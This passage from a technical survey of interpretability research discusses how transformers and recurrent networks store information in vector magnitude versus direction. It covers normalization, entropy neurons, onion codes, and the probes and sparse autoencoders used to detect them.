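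The stream can also include a fixed vector that lets the network recover the scale after normalization. Suppose the stream contains s(a + 0.4b + 0.16c) + e, where e is a fixed vector of length 1, perpendicular to the rest. At s = 1, the normalized components along a and e are both 0.68. At s = 2, they are 0.83 and 0.42. The ratio of the a component to the e component is exactly s, the amount of a that the layer must subtract. A network could therefore work out how much to subtract, but it would have to approximate a division, and small errors would still accumulate over many tokens.

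The reading of e alone is 1 divided by the vector's length before normalization. Normalization therefore lets a linear probe read the reciprocal of the overall norm along one fixed direction.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to explain how a model might tell true statements from false ones. Each training sequence contains two subject-attribute pairs, such as "France, Paris, Italy, Rome". In some sequences both attributes are correct, and in the others both are random. A model that detects an error in the first pair can therefore predict the second attribute better by assigning the correct one a lower probability.

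The simplest version of the model has a single attention layer that averages contributions from the tokens so far. Each subject contributes a negative copy of itself, and each attribute contributes a positive copy of the subject it belongs to. The two copies of France cancel after "France, Paris", but a negative France and a positive Italy remain after "France, Rome". The contributions to the model's predictions are similar. France raises the score for Paris, and Rome lowers its own score, so these contributions also cancel only if the statement is true. True statements therefore leave a shorter vector than false ones.

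Suppose that every contribution has strength 1, which the averaging over two tokens reduces to ½. The vector at the attribute also holds the attribute's own embedding and a marker for its position, both of length 1. For a true statement nothing else remains, and the squared length is 1 + 1 = 2. For a false statement there are four perpendicular leftovers of size ½, which add 4 × ¼ = 1 and bring the squared length to 3. (The paper's own calculation omits the halving, which makes the gap larger but does not affect the theorem.)

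The second theorem in the paper states that, with this structure, true and false statements are not linearly separable without normalization and are separable with it. To see why they are inseparable without it, take these four statements:

- **True:** France, Paris; Italy, Rome.
- **False:** France, Rome; Italy, Paris.

Before normalization, each vector is the sum of a part that depends on the subject and a part that depends on the attribute, so the two true vectors have the same sum as the two false ones. A linear probe must then give both pairs the same total score, so it cannot place both true statements above a cut-off and both false ones below it.

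Normalization divides each vector by its length. The position marker, which was 1 in every case, becomes 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for true statements and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for false ones. A probe that reads only the marker, with a threshold between these values, classifies every statement correctly.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a one-layer model with trainable embeddings and attention. It memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches but began to encode truth linearly only after about 7,500. A linear probe performed at chance on the vectors before normalization but succeeded on the vectors after it. Whether the same information looks linear can therefore depend on where researchers attach the probe.

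This result comes from very small models, and Ravfogel and colleagues doubt that real language models use the same mechanism. In the middle and late layers of the pretrained model LLaMA3-8B, their linear probe identified true statements with more than 95 per cent accuracy, but they did not test whether vector length contributed.

### Neurons that control confidence

There is better evidence that pretrained models use vector length to control how confident their predictions are. Just before the output, a transformer normalizes its final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives every possible next token a score for the softmax.

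Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied last-layer neurons with large output weights that hardly affect any token's score directly. Earlier researchers had noticed these neurons and called them entropy neurons, after the measure of how spread out the probabilities are. In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding maps about a dozen of the 768 directions in the final vector to nearly zero, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely into those directions.

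When an entropy neuron makes the final vector longer, it increases the divisor in layer normalization, which shrinks everything else in the vector, including the parts that determine the tokens' scores. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 2, so the leading one has a probability of 88 per cent. If the neuron doubles the vector's length, the difference falls to 1 and the leading token's probability to 73 per cent, though it still ranks first.

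Stolfo and colleagues tested this explanation by fixing individual neurons at their average values and measuring the change in the model's loss, once with the divisor free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it removed much of the effect on loss, and in some cases most of it. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

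Entropy neurons do not seem to explain why further training often changes a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions that had received further training and found largely the same entropy neurons, with similar properties, in both.

Entropy neurons show that a normalized network can use overall norm. They adjust only the spread of the next-token probabilities, just before the output. This is far from an onion code, which stores several items at different scales for later layers to recover.

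### Models without normalization

Researchers can also test what normalization contributes by removing it from a trained model. They replace the varying divisor with a fixed number and train the model further. The resulting step is linear, so they can merge it into the neighbouring weights.

Heimersheim first did this with GPT-2 Small. Fixing every divisor at once broke the model irreparably, but fixing them one after another let it recover. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. Kanavalau and colleagues instead gradually removed all the chosen normalization steps together, sometimes keeping the final one.

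The table compares these versions with models that received similar further training but kept normalization. It gives the average loss on web text, where lower is better.

| GPT-2 size | Normalization kept | All removed (Baroni) | All but the final one removed (Kanavalau) | All removed (Kanavalau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
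| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

With the largest increase, 0.067, the model gives the correct token about 6 per cent less probability on a typical prediction. Even a small increase can matter, since Heimersheim estimates that 0.05 is roughly the difference in loss between a model of 117 million parameters and one of 93 million. Baroni and colleagues also found that longer training didn't close the gap. On a broader collection of texts, their XL model without normalization made such extreme errors on a few sequences that its average loss rose to 130, although its median loss was close to the original's.

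Two further experiments support the same conclusion. Kanavalau and colleagues trained models of 1 to 30 million parameters from scratch on simple stories and removed normalization during training. The loss rose by less than 2 per cent. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, removed all 25 normalization steps from a model of GPT-2's size with modified attention and activation functions. The loss rose by only 0.0087, but the model without normalization trained for 5,000 more steps than the comparison model, which may hide part of the increase.

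Removing normalization changes how models use length. In Baroni and colleagues' version of GPT-2 Medium without normalization, the first token's vector stayed between about 300 and 500 in length instead of growing to 3,600. Entropy neurons no longer had any effect, as Stolfo and colleagues' account predicts. The model also became overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the entropy neurons' loss of effect is only part of the reason.

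Kanavalau and colleagues prove that, with the final normalization step in place, lengthening the final vector without changing its direction does not change the loss. Without that step, whenever the correct token already has the highest score, training can reduce the loss further by lengthening the vector, which widens every difference between scores. In their experiments, the scores grew rapidly unless they added a penalty that kept the vector near a set length.

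These results suggest that GPT-2 needs differences in overall norm for little besides confidence. Baroni and colleagues trained their models to keep the norm similar at every position, and performance barely dropped. But the results don't count against onion codes, because dividing by a fixed number preserves relative magnitudes just as dividing by a varying one does. Further training might also have moved information from the norm into direction.

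Removing normalization would make one part of peeling easier and another harder. With a fixed divisor, a layer could read the absolute size of each component and so subtract the outermost token exactly. But nothing would then scale the next token up to the standard size, so later layers would have to detect smaller and smaller components.

Some researchers replace normalization with another function. One such function, Dynamic Tanh, applies tanh(αx) to each coordinate separately, with a learned α. Kanavalau and colleagues describe it as competitive with normalization in several settings. The tanh function leaves small numbers almost unchanged and flattens large ones towards 1 or −1. If a, b and c each have their own coordinate and α is 1, the sizes 1, 0.4 and 0.16 become 0.76, 0.38 and 0.16. At ten times the scale they become 1.00, 1.00 and 0.92, and the order is nearly lost. Dynamic Tanh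 therefore lets a layer use overall size but can blur relative magnitudes, the reverse of what normalization does.

None of these removal studies reports a search for onion codes or other magnitude-coded sequences. Baroni and colleagues published their models with matching versions that keep normalization, so researchers could run the same search on both.

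## Small transformers that store order as relative magnitude

Layer normalization preserves relative magnitudes, so a transformer could in principle use them to store order. *Order by Scale*, a 2025 workshop paper, describes a small transformer that learned to do this. The network has attention layers but no MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that normally follow attention. It is trained to copy an ordered pair of tokens, which must pass through a single vector on the way to the output. That vector is a weighted sum of the two tokens' vectors, and the weights encode the order. To its authors' knowledge, this is the first controlled demonstration of such a mechanism in an attention-only transformer.

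### How attention weights can record order

An attention layer has one or more heads. Each head computes its own attention weights and has its own matrix for turning token vectors into the values that it adds up. Suppose that one head, at a position after both tokens, gives the first token a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If a is (1, 0) and b is (0, 1), and we leave out the value matrix, the head produces these vectors:

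| Pair | With equal weights | With weights 0.73 and 0.27 |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.73, 0.27) |
| b, a | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.27, 0.73) |
| a, a | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| b, b | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If an attention head weights two tokens a and b equally, its output does not record their order, even when position markers are added to the tokens. With marker p₁ added to the first token and p₂ to the second, the equally weighted sum contains a, b, p₁ and p₂ whichever token came first, so it does not show which marker belongs to which token. A single head that reads tokens in this additive form can therefore record their order only by weighting them unequally.

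Widening the vector would not change this, because the head would still apply the same matrix to both tokens. A transformer can therefore store order as relative magnitude because of how its parts are connected, even if the vector has ample capacity.

With a second attention head, a model could instead store the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are different matrices. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* calls this additive matrix binding, and *Order by Scale* contrasts its own result with it. If A and B are random rotations, each token has one direction for first place and another, nearly perpendicular direction for second place, so a linear probe can read either place. The survey compares this to attention layers, but notes that the matrices of different heads are not guaranteed to differ this much.

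The relative-magnitude code is the special case in which A and B are the same matrix at two strengths, so the two places share their directions. This halves the number of directions the code needs but makes the second token harder to read. With three or more possible tokens, a linear readout that gives stronger tokens higher scores ranks the first token highest, while one that gives them lower scores ranks an absent token highest. No other linear readout recovers the second token for every pair, so the decoder needs a nonlinear step, such as peeling.

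The stronger token can be the second one, because attention scores usually depend on the token as well as its position. Suppose *a* adds 2 to its own score in either position, *b* adds nothing, and being first adds 1. In the sequence *a*, *b*, the scores are 3 and 0, and *a* gets 95% of the weight. In *b*, *a*, they are 1 and 2, and *a* still gets 73%. A decoder can distinguish the two orders only if it accounts for the share *a* normally gets. If being first added nothing, *a* would get 88% in both cases and the order would be lost.

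Graded attention weights are not enough to show that a network stores positions by size. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model for a Simple Sorting Task* (2025) describes small transformers that had to sort tokens without being told their numerical values. In the clearest case, the last row of attention weights for a fully sorted input had the same order as the tokens. These weights followed each token's rank, but rank alone gives no information about a token's position in an unsorted input. Another highly accurate network had weights that varied much more and were more often out of order, so a clean ordering does not seem to be necessary for the task.

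### An autoencoder latent that carries order in its value

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition*, a 2026 follow-up, trained sparse autoencoders on the pair-copying model. Each entry in an autoencoder's dictionary has an activation, called a latent, that gives the entry's strength for a particular input. In this model, some latents distinguished the two orders by their value, whereas researchers often check only whether a latent is on.

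In one autoencoder, a single latent had a correlation of 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first token than to the second. For 98 per cent of the latents, the absolute correlation was below 0.004. A straight-line fit to the single latent accounts for about 65 per cent of the variance in the attention difference. The correlation also shows that this difference varied between inputs, so the model did not apply one fixed pair of weights.

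Scaling this latent made the model swap 49.8 per cent of all its outputs, or 77.8 per cent of those for which the latent was active. This is stronger evidence than the correlation because it shows that the model uses the quantity. If scaling leaves an inactive latent at zero, these percentages imply that the latent was active for about 64 per cent of outputs, so recording only whether it was active would miss much of the information it carries.

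The latent only partly accounts for the order. More than a fifth of the outputs did not swap even when it was active, and the model must be using something else for the remaining 36 per cent of outputs. These figures come from a single autoencoder, and another trained on the same vectors might divide the information differently.

An autoencoder would represent additive matrix binding differently. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* predicts "echo features", where the dictionary contains two entries for the same token, one for each place. A researcher might not notice that the two entries are related, but could at least see a switch between them, because one would turn off and the other would turn on.

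### From two tokens to nine

*Order by Scale* contrasts its relative-magnitude mechanism with the onion code in recurrent networks, which it says uses absolute magnitude. These labels exaggerate the difference, since peeling also depends on which component is strongest. But the toy onion model can mark a lone token as second by storing it at scale 0.4. Attention weights sum to 1, so a head that reads only one token gives it full weight whatever its position, and a token's magnitude in the pair code is meaningful only relative to the other token's.

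A single attention head could store the order of a much longer sequence in this way. If the attention score falls by 0.92 from each token to the next, each attention weight is 0.4 times the one before. The first of nine tokens then gets a weight of 0.60, the second 0.24 and the ninth about 0.0004. The head adds all nine weighted tokens to one vector in a single step, whereas the GRU had to lower its gates gradually over the sequence.

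Reading such a vector is much harder, because errors build up during peeling. In a pair, only one token remains once the decoder has found the other, so errors don't build up and the network doesn't need to feed its outputs back repeatedly. Sharing directions also saves much less in a pair, where it cuts the number of directions to a half, than in a nine-token sequence, where it cuts the number to a ninth. The pair-copying result shows that a transformer can learn and use the simplest version of the code, but it is weak evidence that one would learn to peel a long sequence.

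### How the constraints affect the result

The shared vector is probably the most important constraint. A language model can usually attend to the original tokens, so it doesn't need to recover them from a mixture. But a bottleneck can arise without being imposed. According to the follow-up study, transformers trained on graph problems can compress structured sequences into fixed-size vectors.

Leaving out MLP layers can make the magnitude code more necessary but also harder to read. An MLP layer before the attention step could combine a token with its position marker and give "a in first place" its own direction, so the model wouldn't need the magnitude code. An MLP layer after the attention step could do the nonlinear reading that the code requires. Large models also have many heads in each layer, and two heads with different matrices can already write the two tokens along different directions.

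Normalization is less of an obstacle, since a pair code needs only relative magnitudes and could work with or without it.

These constraints make the result unlikely to describe how large models usually store order. But the mechanism relies mainly on attention heads giving tokens unequal weights, which happens in any transformer. A researcher who finds that the magnitude of tokens in a large model varies with their position would still need to show that later layers use that magnitude. *Order by Scale* leaves removing the constraints and looking for the mechanism in language models to future work.

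### Separate addresses and payloads

Another small attention-only transformer stored relations mainly by direction. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* describes this two-layer network, which answers questions about facts such as "Alice lives in Paris". *Investigating Relational Composition*, a write-up by one of the project's members, gives the details. The network has two heads in each layer and a width of 256. Each prompt contains five to eight facts, each with an entity, a relation, a second entity and a comma. The question then gives a relation and a first entity, and the network must return the matching second entity. After 16 million training examples, it did so without error.

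The first layer collects each fact at its comma. One head writes an address that identifies the first entity and the relation, and the other writes the payload, which is the answer. Each head in the second layer compares the question with the addresses and retrieves the payload from the matching comma, which was the correct one in every test prompt.

The address is close to a plain sum. The project averaged the address vectors for each of 1,000 entity-relation pairs. Adding a shared vector, a vector for the entity and a vector for the relation explained 99.8 per cent of the variance in these averages. A plain sum loses order, but this doesn't matter here because an entity cannot be mistaken for a relation. The payload comes from a separate head, and linear probes could read it perfectly from that head's output but not at all from the other head's.

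The project confirmed the addresses' role by editing them. Copying the correct address to the comma of a wrong fact made the network score the right and wrong answers about equally. Corrupting the original address as well made it switch to the wrong answer. The right answer's score went from 24.46 above the wrong one's to 24.49 below it.

Sparse autoencoders also gave an incomplete picture of this network. After the outputs of both heads were combined, a linear probe read the joint address with 100 per cent accuracy, but the best single latent for each address had an average F1 score of only 0.195, compared with 0.958 for the payload. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both misses and false alarms.) A low autoencoder score therefore does not show that a network stores information by magnitude, because the address here was linear but had no clean latent of its own.

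### Rank as a position along a line

Order can also mean rank, such as which of two numbers is larger. In *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations*, Hindupur, Fel and Ba (2026) trained a one-layer attention model to report the largest number so far in a sequence of 100 numbers from 1 to 1,000. The model's attention scores are products of the numbers' own vectors, with no trained matrices or normalization in between.

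In this design, when the current number is smaller than an earlier one, its vector must score higher with the earlier number's vector than with itself. A vector's score with itself is its squared length, so the larger number must have the longer vector. If each number's score with the next must be at least κ times its score with itself, each vector must be at least κ times as long as the one before. Even at κ = 1.01, the vector for 1,000 would be at least 20,000 times as long as the vector for 1.

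Hindupur and colleagues prove that if the model only had to compare numbers, the most economical vectors would all point the same way and differ only in length. But the model also has to output the largest number, and its linear readout adds no constants. Such a readout ranks the possible answers identically for all vectors that point the same way, so the model would always output the same number. The trained model's vectors avoid this problem by having a second component, perpendicular to the main direction.

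The researchers tested the two components by replacing one at a time with the same component from a larger number. Replacing the component along the main direction made the model keep selecting the old number, as if it were larger, at 40 per cent of the relevant positions. It changed which number the model named at under 1 per cent. Replacing the perpendicular component changed the named number at 92 per cent of positions and the selection at under 3 per cent. Magnitude therefore mainly affected which number the model selected, and direction mainly affected which number it named, although the model often erred when two numbers were close and the larger came first.

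RMSNorm would preserve the pair code but not a pure ray, because it would turn all the ray's points into the same vector. The ray also depends on how the model computes attention. The dominant direction disappeared when Hindupur and colleagues replaced dot products with distances between vectors.

Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, found a similar line in a more conventional one-layer transformer, with MLP neurons and layer normalization. Singh trained it only on neighbouring pairs from a hidden ranking and tested it on pairs further apart. With 15 items, the main axis of the token vectors had a correlation of 0.96 with the hidden ranking when the model did best on distant pairs. Further training weakened both the line and performance on distant pairs.

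Singh attributes the line to weight decay, a penalty on large weights. If a fixed readout must separate neighbours by at least γ, any component off the readout direction adds length without increasing the separation. The shortest solution places item i of N, counting from 0, at γ(i − (N − 1)/2), so the items are evenly spaced and centred on zero.

This argument replaces the attention, MLP and normalization steps with a single readout. If items lay along a line through zero, normalization would preserve little more than which side of zero each item was on. But the actual model adds a position marker to each token before normalizing, and that marker could act as a fixed reference that preserves an item's distance along the line. Singh did not test this or edit the vectors to check whether the model used the line.

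## Which tests can detect an onion code

A search for onion codes in large models requires reliable tests, and those tests need checking on a network known to have such a code. The best-documented example is the GRU of width 64 that receives its own output.

### Five probes on a known case

Csordás and colleagues trained five probes to recover whole sequences from the stored vector. The linear probe and the multilayer probe both score every possible token at every position at once, but the multilayer probe is a small network that includes a nonlinear step. The two recurrent probes are new GRUs that start from the stored vector and output one token per step. One receives each output as its next input and the other does not. The onion probe subtracts each token from the vector before it decodes the next. The table gives the share of sequences that each probe recovered, averaged over five networks.

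| Probe | Width 64, with feedback (onion code) | Width 64, without feedback (mostly linear) | Width 1024, with feedback (separate subspaces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Multilayer | 0.04 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent, without feedback | 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Recurrent, with feedback | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the onion code, the multilayer probe fails almost as badly as the linear one. Someone who tried only these two probes would wrongly conclude that the vector no longer held the sequence. A large enough nonlinear probe could represent the right answer, but the number of cuts it must learn grows rapidly with the length of the sequence, as in the toy model. A failed nonlinear probe is therefore weak evidence that information is absent.

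The scores count a sequence as recovered only if every token is correct, which may make the failures look more complete than they are. A probe that read each token correctly 60 per cent of the time would recover about 1 per cent of nine-token sequences. Accuracy at each position would be more informative. In a large model, a decline from early to late positions, as with linear probes on the toy code, could be a sign of an onion code, although the model might also just remember later items less well.

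### The onion probe and the onion edit

Like the onion edit, the onion probe learns one vector per token and a scale s = gγʲ + βj + b for position j, with separate values of g, γ, β and b for each coordinate. It works like this:

1. Start with the stored vector and set j to 1.
2. Pass the current vector through a small classifier and output the token with the highest score.
3. Multiply that token's learned vector by s, coordinate by coordinate, and subtract the result from the current vector.
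4. Add 1 to j and return to step 2, until the sequence is complete.

The classifier has two layers and a layer normalization step. Csordás and colleagues found that it could learn without normalization, but much more slowly. This makes sense if normalization rescales each newly exposed token to a standard size, as in the earlier calculation.

The onion edit makes one replacement at the fitted scale, and the original GRU decodes the result, so a success shows that the change affects the GRU's output. The probe trains its own classifier, so it can succeed on information the GRU never uses.

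### False positives

A high score on either test does not show that a network uses an onion code. The edit also scores 0.94 at width 1024, where the subspaces are separate. The onion probe is even less selective. It recovers 96 per cent of sequences from the width-64 networks without feedback, although a linear probe can mostly read their codes.

The edit can roughly imitate the wide networks' gates, which also close in order. Csordás and colleagues add that the formula can't reproduce every sharp closing, but that coordinates with different decay rates can partly compensate.

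Because each coordinate has its own scale, the test can fit a code in which position changes the direction. Suppose, for example, that the first coordinate stores only the first token and the second coordinate only the second, which is a perfectly separate code. Give a token the learned vector (1, 1). If the first coordinate has g = 100, γ = 0.01 and no other terms, its scale is 1 at the first position and 0.01 at the second. If the second coordinate has β = 1, b = −1 and g = 0, its scale is 0 at the first position and 1 at the second. The edit then adds (1, 0) at the first position and (0.01, 1) at the second. These directions are almost perpendicular, although the edit uses a single vector for the token.

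A positive result therefore points to an onion code only if the linear tests fail on the same vectors. Comparing the two recurrent probes provides another check, because they differ only in whether they receive their own output. On the onion code, this feedback raises the score from 0.25 to 0.98. On the width-64 networks trained without feedback, it adds only 0.02, and at width 1024 it adds nothing.

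Making the decoder as flexible as possible does not remove the need for specially designed tests, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They study tests that translate a network's internal vectors into the variables of a proposed algorithm, swap one variable between two runs, and check the output. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted nonlinear translation can match any network to any algorithm. In one experiment, such translations learned the task themselves and so scored 100 per cent on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all.

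The onion edit has fewer adjustable parameters than the search for position subspaces, so parameter count can't explain the edit's advantage on the onion code. At width 64, the edit has 2,176 parameters, with 30 × 64 for the token vectors and 4 × 64 for the scales. The search has 2,656, with 2,016 in the rotation and 640 in the table that assigns coordinates to positions.

### What a sparse autoencoder would find

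A standard sparse autoencoder might reconstruct an onion code perfectly without revealing the order of the tokens. In the two-token example, a dictionary with one entry for a and one for b reproduces all eight stored vectors exactly. Six of the eight sequences turn on both latents, so a researcher who records only which latents are on would learn only that the sequence contains an a and a b. For the sequence a, b, a, the latents are 1.16 and 0.4. Someone who takes a latent's value as intensity would read 1.16 as "strongly a", but it is the sum of the contributions from a in the first and third positions. The graded latents in the trained pair-copying transformer pose the same problem.

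With longer sequences, an autoencoder can also score very well on reconstruction while losing most of the tokens. Many autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest latents. If one keeps three latents for a sequence of nine different tokens, with perpendicular directions and γ = 0.4, it loses six of the tokens but keeps 99.6 per cent of the vector's squared length. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, treats good reconstruction and recovery of the underlying structure as separate goals.

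Perfect reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an autoencoder has found the right directions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* proves this for the simplest magnitude code, a single direction v with a varying strength. An autoencoder can replace v with two directions that tilt away from it on opposite sides. When both are equally active, their sideways parts cancel, leaving the right multiple of v. There are infinitely many such pairs, so two autoencoders can both have zero error while their active directions are nearly perpendicular.

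The values of the latents may also be wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) derives a solution in which autoencoders shrink features that overlap with many others, and sometimes lose them. Shrinkage matters little when one only wants to know whether a feature is present, but in an onion code it could make a token appear to be in the wrong position.

### Autoencoders that peel

Some autoencoders replace the usual one-step encoder with matching pursuit, an older signal-processing method. At each step the encoder finds the dictionary direction that best matches what is left of the vector, records its strength and subtracts it. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) presented such an autoencoder, built partly in response to the onion result. On artificial data with parent and child features, the autoencoder recovered the structure when sibling features overlapped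 little or moderately, whereas the standard designs merged children with parents or distorted the relations between siblings. With the same number of active features, it also reconstructed vectors from four vision models better than the standard designs did. The paper's tests on language models were preliminary.

Matching pursuit also peels off one direction at a time, but it subtracts everything along the direction it selects. Given (1.16, 0.4), it selects a, records 1.16 and subtracts all of it, leaving (0, 0.4). It then selects b and stops. The onion probe would have subtracted only 1 × a, leaving the 0.16 that belongs to the third token. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) states that, in general, what remains after each step is perpendicular to the direction just selected. If a token has two copies on the same direction, matching pursuit therefore removes both in one step.

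If all the tokens are different and their directions are perpendicular, the order of selection gives the order of the sequence. But only about 26 per cent of random nine-token sequences from 30 symbols have no repeats. For the rest, a researcher would have to work out the positions from the recorded strengths, which would require already knowing the scales.

The best evidence from a language model comes from *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, which compared encoders on one layer of Qwen3-4B. Each autoencoder could use 32 features per vector. Replacing the model's vectors with the reconstructions raised its loss by 0.041 with matching pursuit and by 0.100 with a standard encoder. The paper attributes the difference to feature strengths that fall steeply from the largest to the smallest, which suits matching pursuit because it removes the largest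 first. A toy onion code has this profile, but so does any vector with a few extreme components, and the paper points to such outliers. An encoder that repeatedly corrected all its estimates together gave no clear benefit on Qwen, so extra computation alone doesn't explain matching pursuit's advantage.

Better reconstruction can also mislead. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated vectors of 768 coordinates by adding features from a known set of 16,384. Matching-pursuit autoencoders used the chance overlaps between directions to improve their reconstructions without learning the true features. These vectors contained no onion code, so a peeling autoencoder's good reconstruction of a large model's vectors is not evidence of an onion code.

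### Decoders that write text

Researchers also train language models to describe another model's internal vectors. *Activation Oracles* (2025) inserts the vectors into a prompt in place of ordinary tokens and asks a question about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. The first turns a vector into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone.

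These decoders generate text one token at a time and receive each token back as input, which helped on the GRUs. In principle, such a decoder could name the strongest item, discount it and name the next. The natural language autoencoder rescales every vector to length 1, but this preserves the relative magnitudes within each vector.

Its training does little to reward peeling, however. The objective is squared error, and in a nine-token onion code with γ = 0.4 and perpendicular directions, the first token accounts for 84 per cent of the squared length and the last six together for 0.4 per cent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoders explained 60 to 80 per cent of the variance, so a description could reach roughly that level without mentioning the later tokens. In a real model, the vector would also hold other information, which would further reduce the reward for describing the list.

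The descriptions were also more often right about themes than about details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Such errors are a problem for recovering an ordered list, which consists entirely of details. Most tests so far have checked for a single property, such as the writer's native language in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

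A decoder that listed the items correctly might have inferred them from the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) addresses this objection by giving the same text to models fine-tuned to hint at different secret words, so the text can't reveal the word. If the decoder fails, the items may still be in the vector, since *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes a concept's presence in a vector from an oracle's ability to report it. Even a correct list obtained from the vector wouldn't show whether the model stores position in direction or in size.

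### A protocol for a large model

These results suggest a search in four steps.

1. **Choose a variable with several items in one vector.** Later layers must depend on that vector and not on the original tokens. Researchers can check this by swapping the vector between two runs and seeing whether the model's recalled list changes. The lists should include the same items in different orders, so that a probe can't succeed by detecting which items are present.

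2. **Compare linear and peeling probes of equal capacity.** The fairest comparison uses the same classifier and the same number of steps, with subtraction switched on in one version and off in the other. An onion code predicts that linear accuracy falls with position and that subtraction restores it. Running both probes on a model with random weights would show how much they can learn without any help from training.

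3. **Edit the vector at a fitted scale.** Researchers should fit the token vectors and scales on some combinations of token and position and test them on others, because an onion code implies that a token's vector carries over to new positions. They should also try a single scale for all coordinates, which can't imitate separate subspaces as the original edit can. This stricter version might miss a real code whose coordinates shrink at different rates, so the two results need to be read together. A subspace swap on the same vectors supplies the linear comparison.

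4. **Plant an onion code and try to find it.** Researchers can add a known sequence to real internal vectors at scales 1, 0.4, 0.16 and so on, then make the whole code weaker until the probes miss it. That gives the smallest code the search could have detected. Planting the same sequence along separate directions tests for false positives. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses a similar range of controls, from autoencoders with random weights to a perfect one built from the known features. A planted code tests only the probes, because the model has never learned to use it. To test the edit, researchers need a network that does use such a code, such as the GRU of width 64 or a transformer trained to pass a list through one narrow vector.

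## Tests of vector length against direction in pretrained language models

Most experiments on magnitude in pretrained language models concern the overall norm, or length, of an internal vector. Researchers change the vector's length or direction and compare the damage, or they test what a probe can decode from each alone. Direction usually matters more than length, with some exceptions. These results are only indirect evidence about onion codes, which depend on relative magnitudes.

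### Matching a rotation to a rescaling

Turning a vector by 10 degrees and lengthening it by 10 per cent are not changes of the same size, so comparing their effects directly would be unfair. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, made the two comparable by moving the vector the same straight-line distance δ in each case. For a vector h of length ‖h‖:

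- **Rescaling** multiplies h by α = 1 ± δ/‖h‖, with the sign chosen at random.
- **Rotation** keeps the length and turns h towards a random perpendicular direction, through the angle θ = arccos(1 − δ²/(2‖h‖²)).

The first formula holds because h and αh are |1 − α| × ‖h‖ apart. The second holds because h and its rotated copy form two equal sides of a triangle, and the square of the third side is 2‖h‖²(1 − cos θ). Setting that equal to δ² gives the angle.

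The main experiments used Pythia-410M, a small open model with layer normalization. In the layers that Vardhan and Teja changed, its vectors typically have lengths between 15 and 25. For a vector of length 20, δ = 1 means a change in length of 5 per cent or a turn of about 3 degrees, and δ = 5 means 25 per cent or 14 degrees. They changed the vectors at every token in each of eight middle layers, and repeated the experiments with five random seeds.

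They measured the model's loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia and tested subject-verb agreement on 200 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs". The unchanged model had a loss of 4.107 and gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in 89.5 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

| δ | Loss increase, rescaling | Loss increase, rotation | Ratio | Agreement, rescaling | Agreement, rotation |
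|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.368 | 42.9 | | |
| 2 | 0.042 | 0.983 | 23.2 | | |
| 5 | 0.700 | 3.757 | 5.4 | 69.1% | 87.9% |
| 10 | 3.262 | 7.061 | 2.2 | 56.0% | 77.1% |
| 15 | 4.600 | 7.718 | 1.7 | 53.5% | 67.4% |
| 20 | 5.433 | 7.750 | 1.4 | | |

Rotation raises the loss up to 42.9 times as much as rescaling. For agreement the order reverses, and at δ = 5 rescaling costs 20.4 points against 1.6 for rotation. Vardhan and Teja conclude that direction and length have partly separate jobs. (The last row is not a clean test of length. Shortening a vector of length 15 by 20 gives α = −1/3, which also reverses its direction.)

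### Why the two effects differ

Normalization accounts for part of the loss result. It removes a rescaling before the next layer's computation but leaves a rotation intact. Changes in length and direction that are matched in the residual stream therefore have different effects on the layers' inputs.

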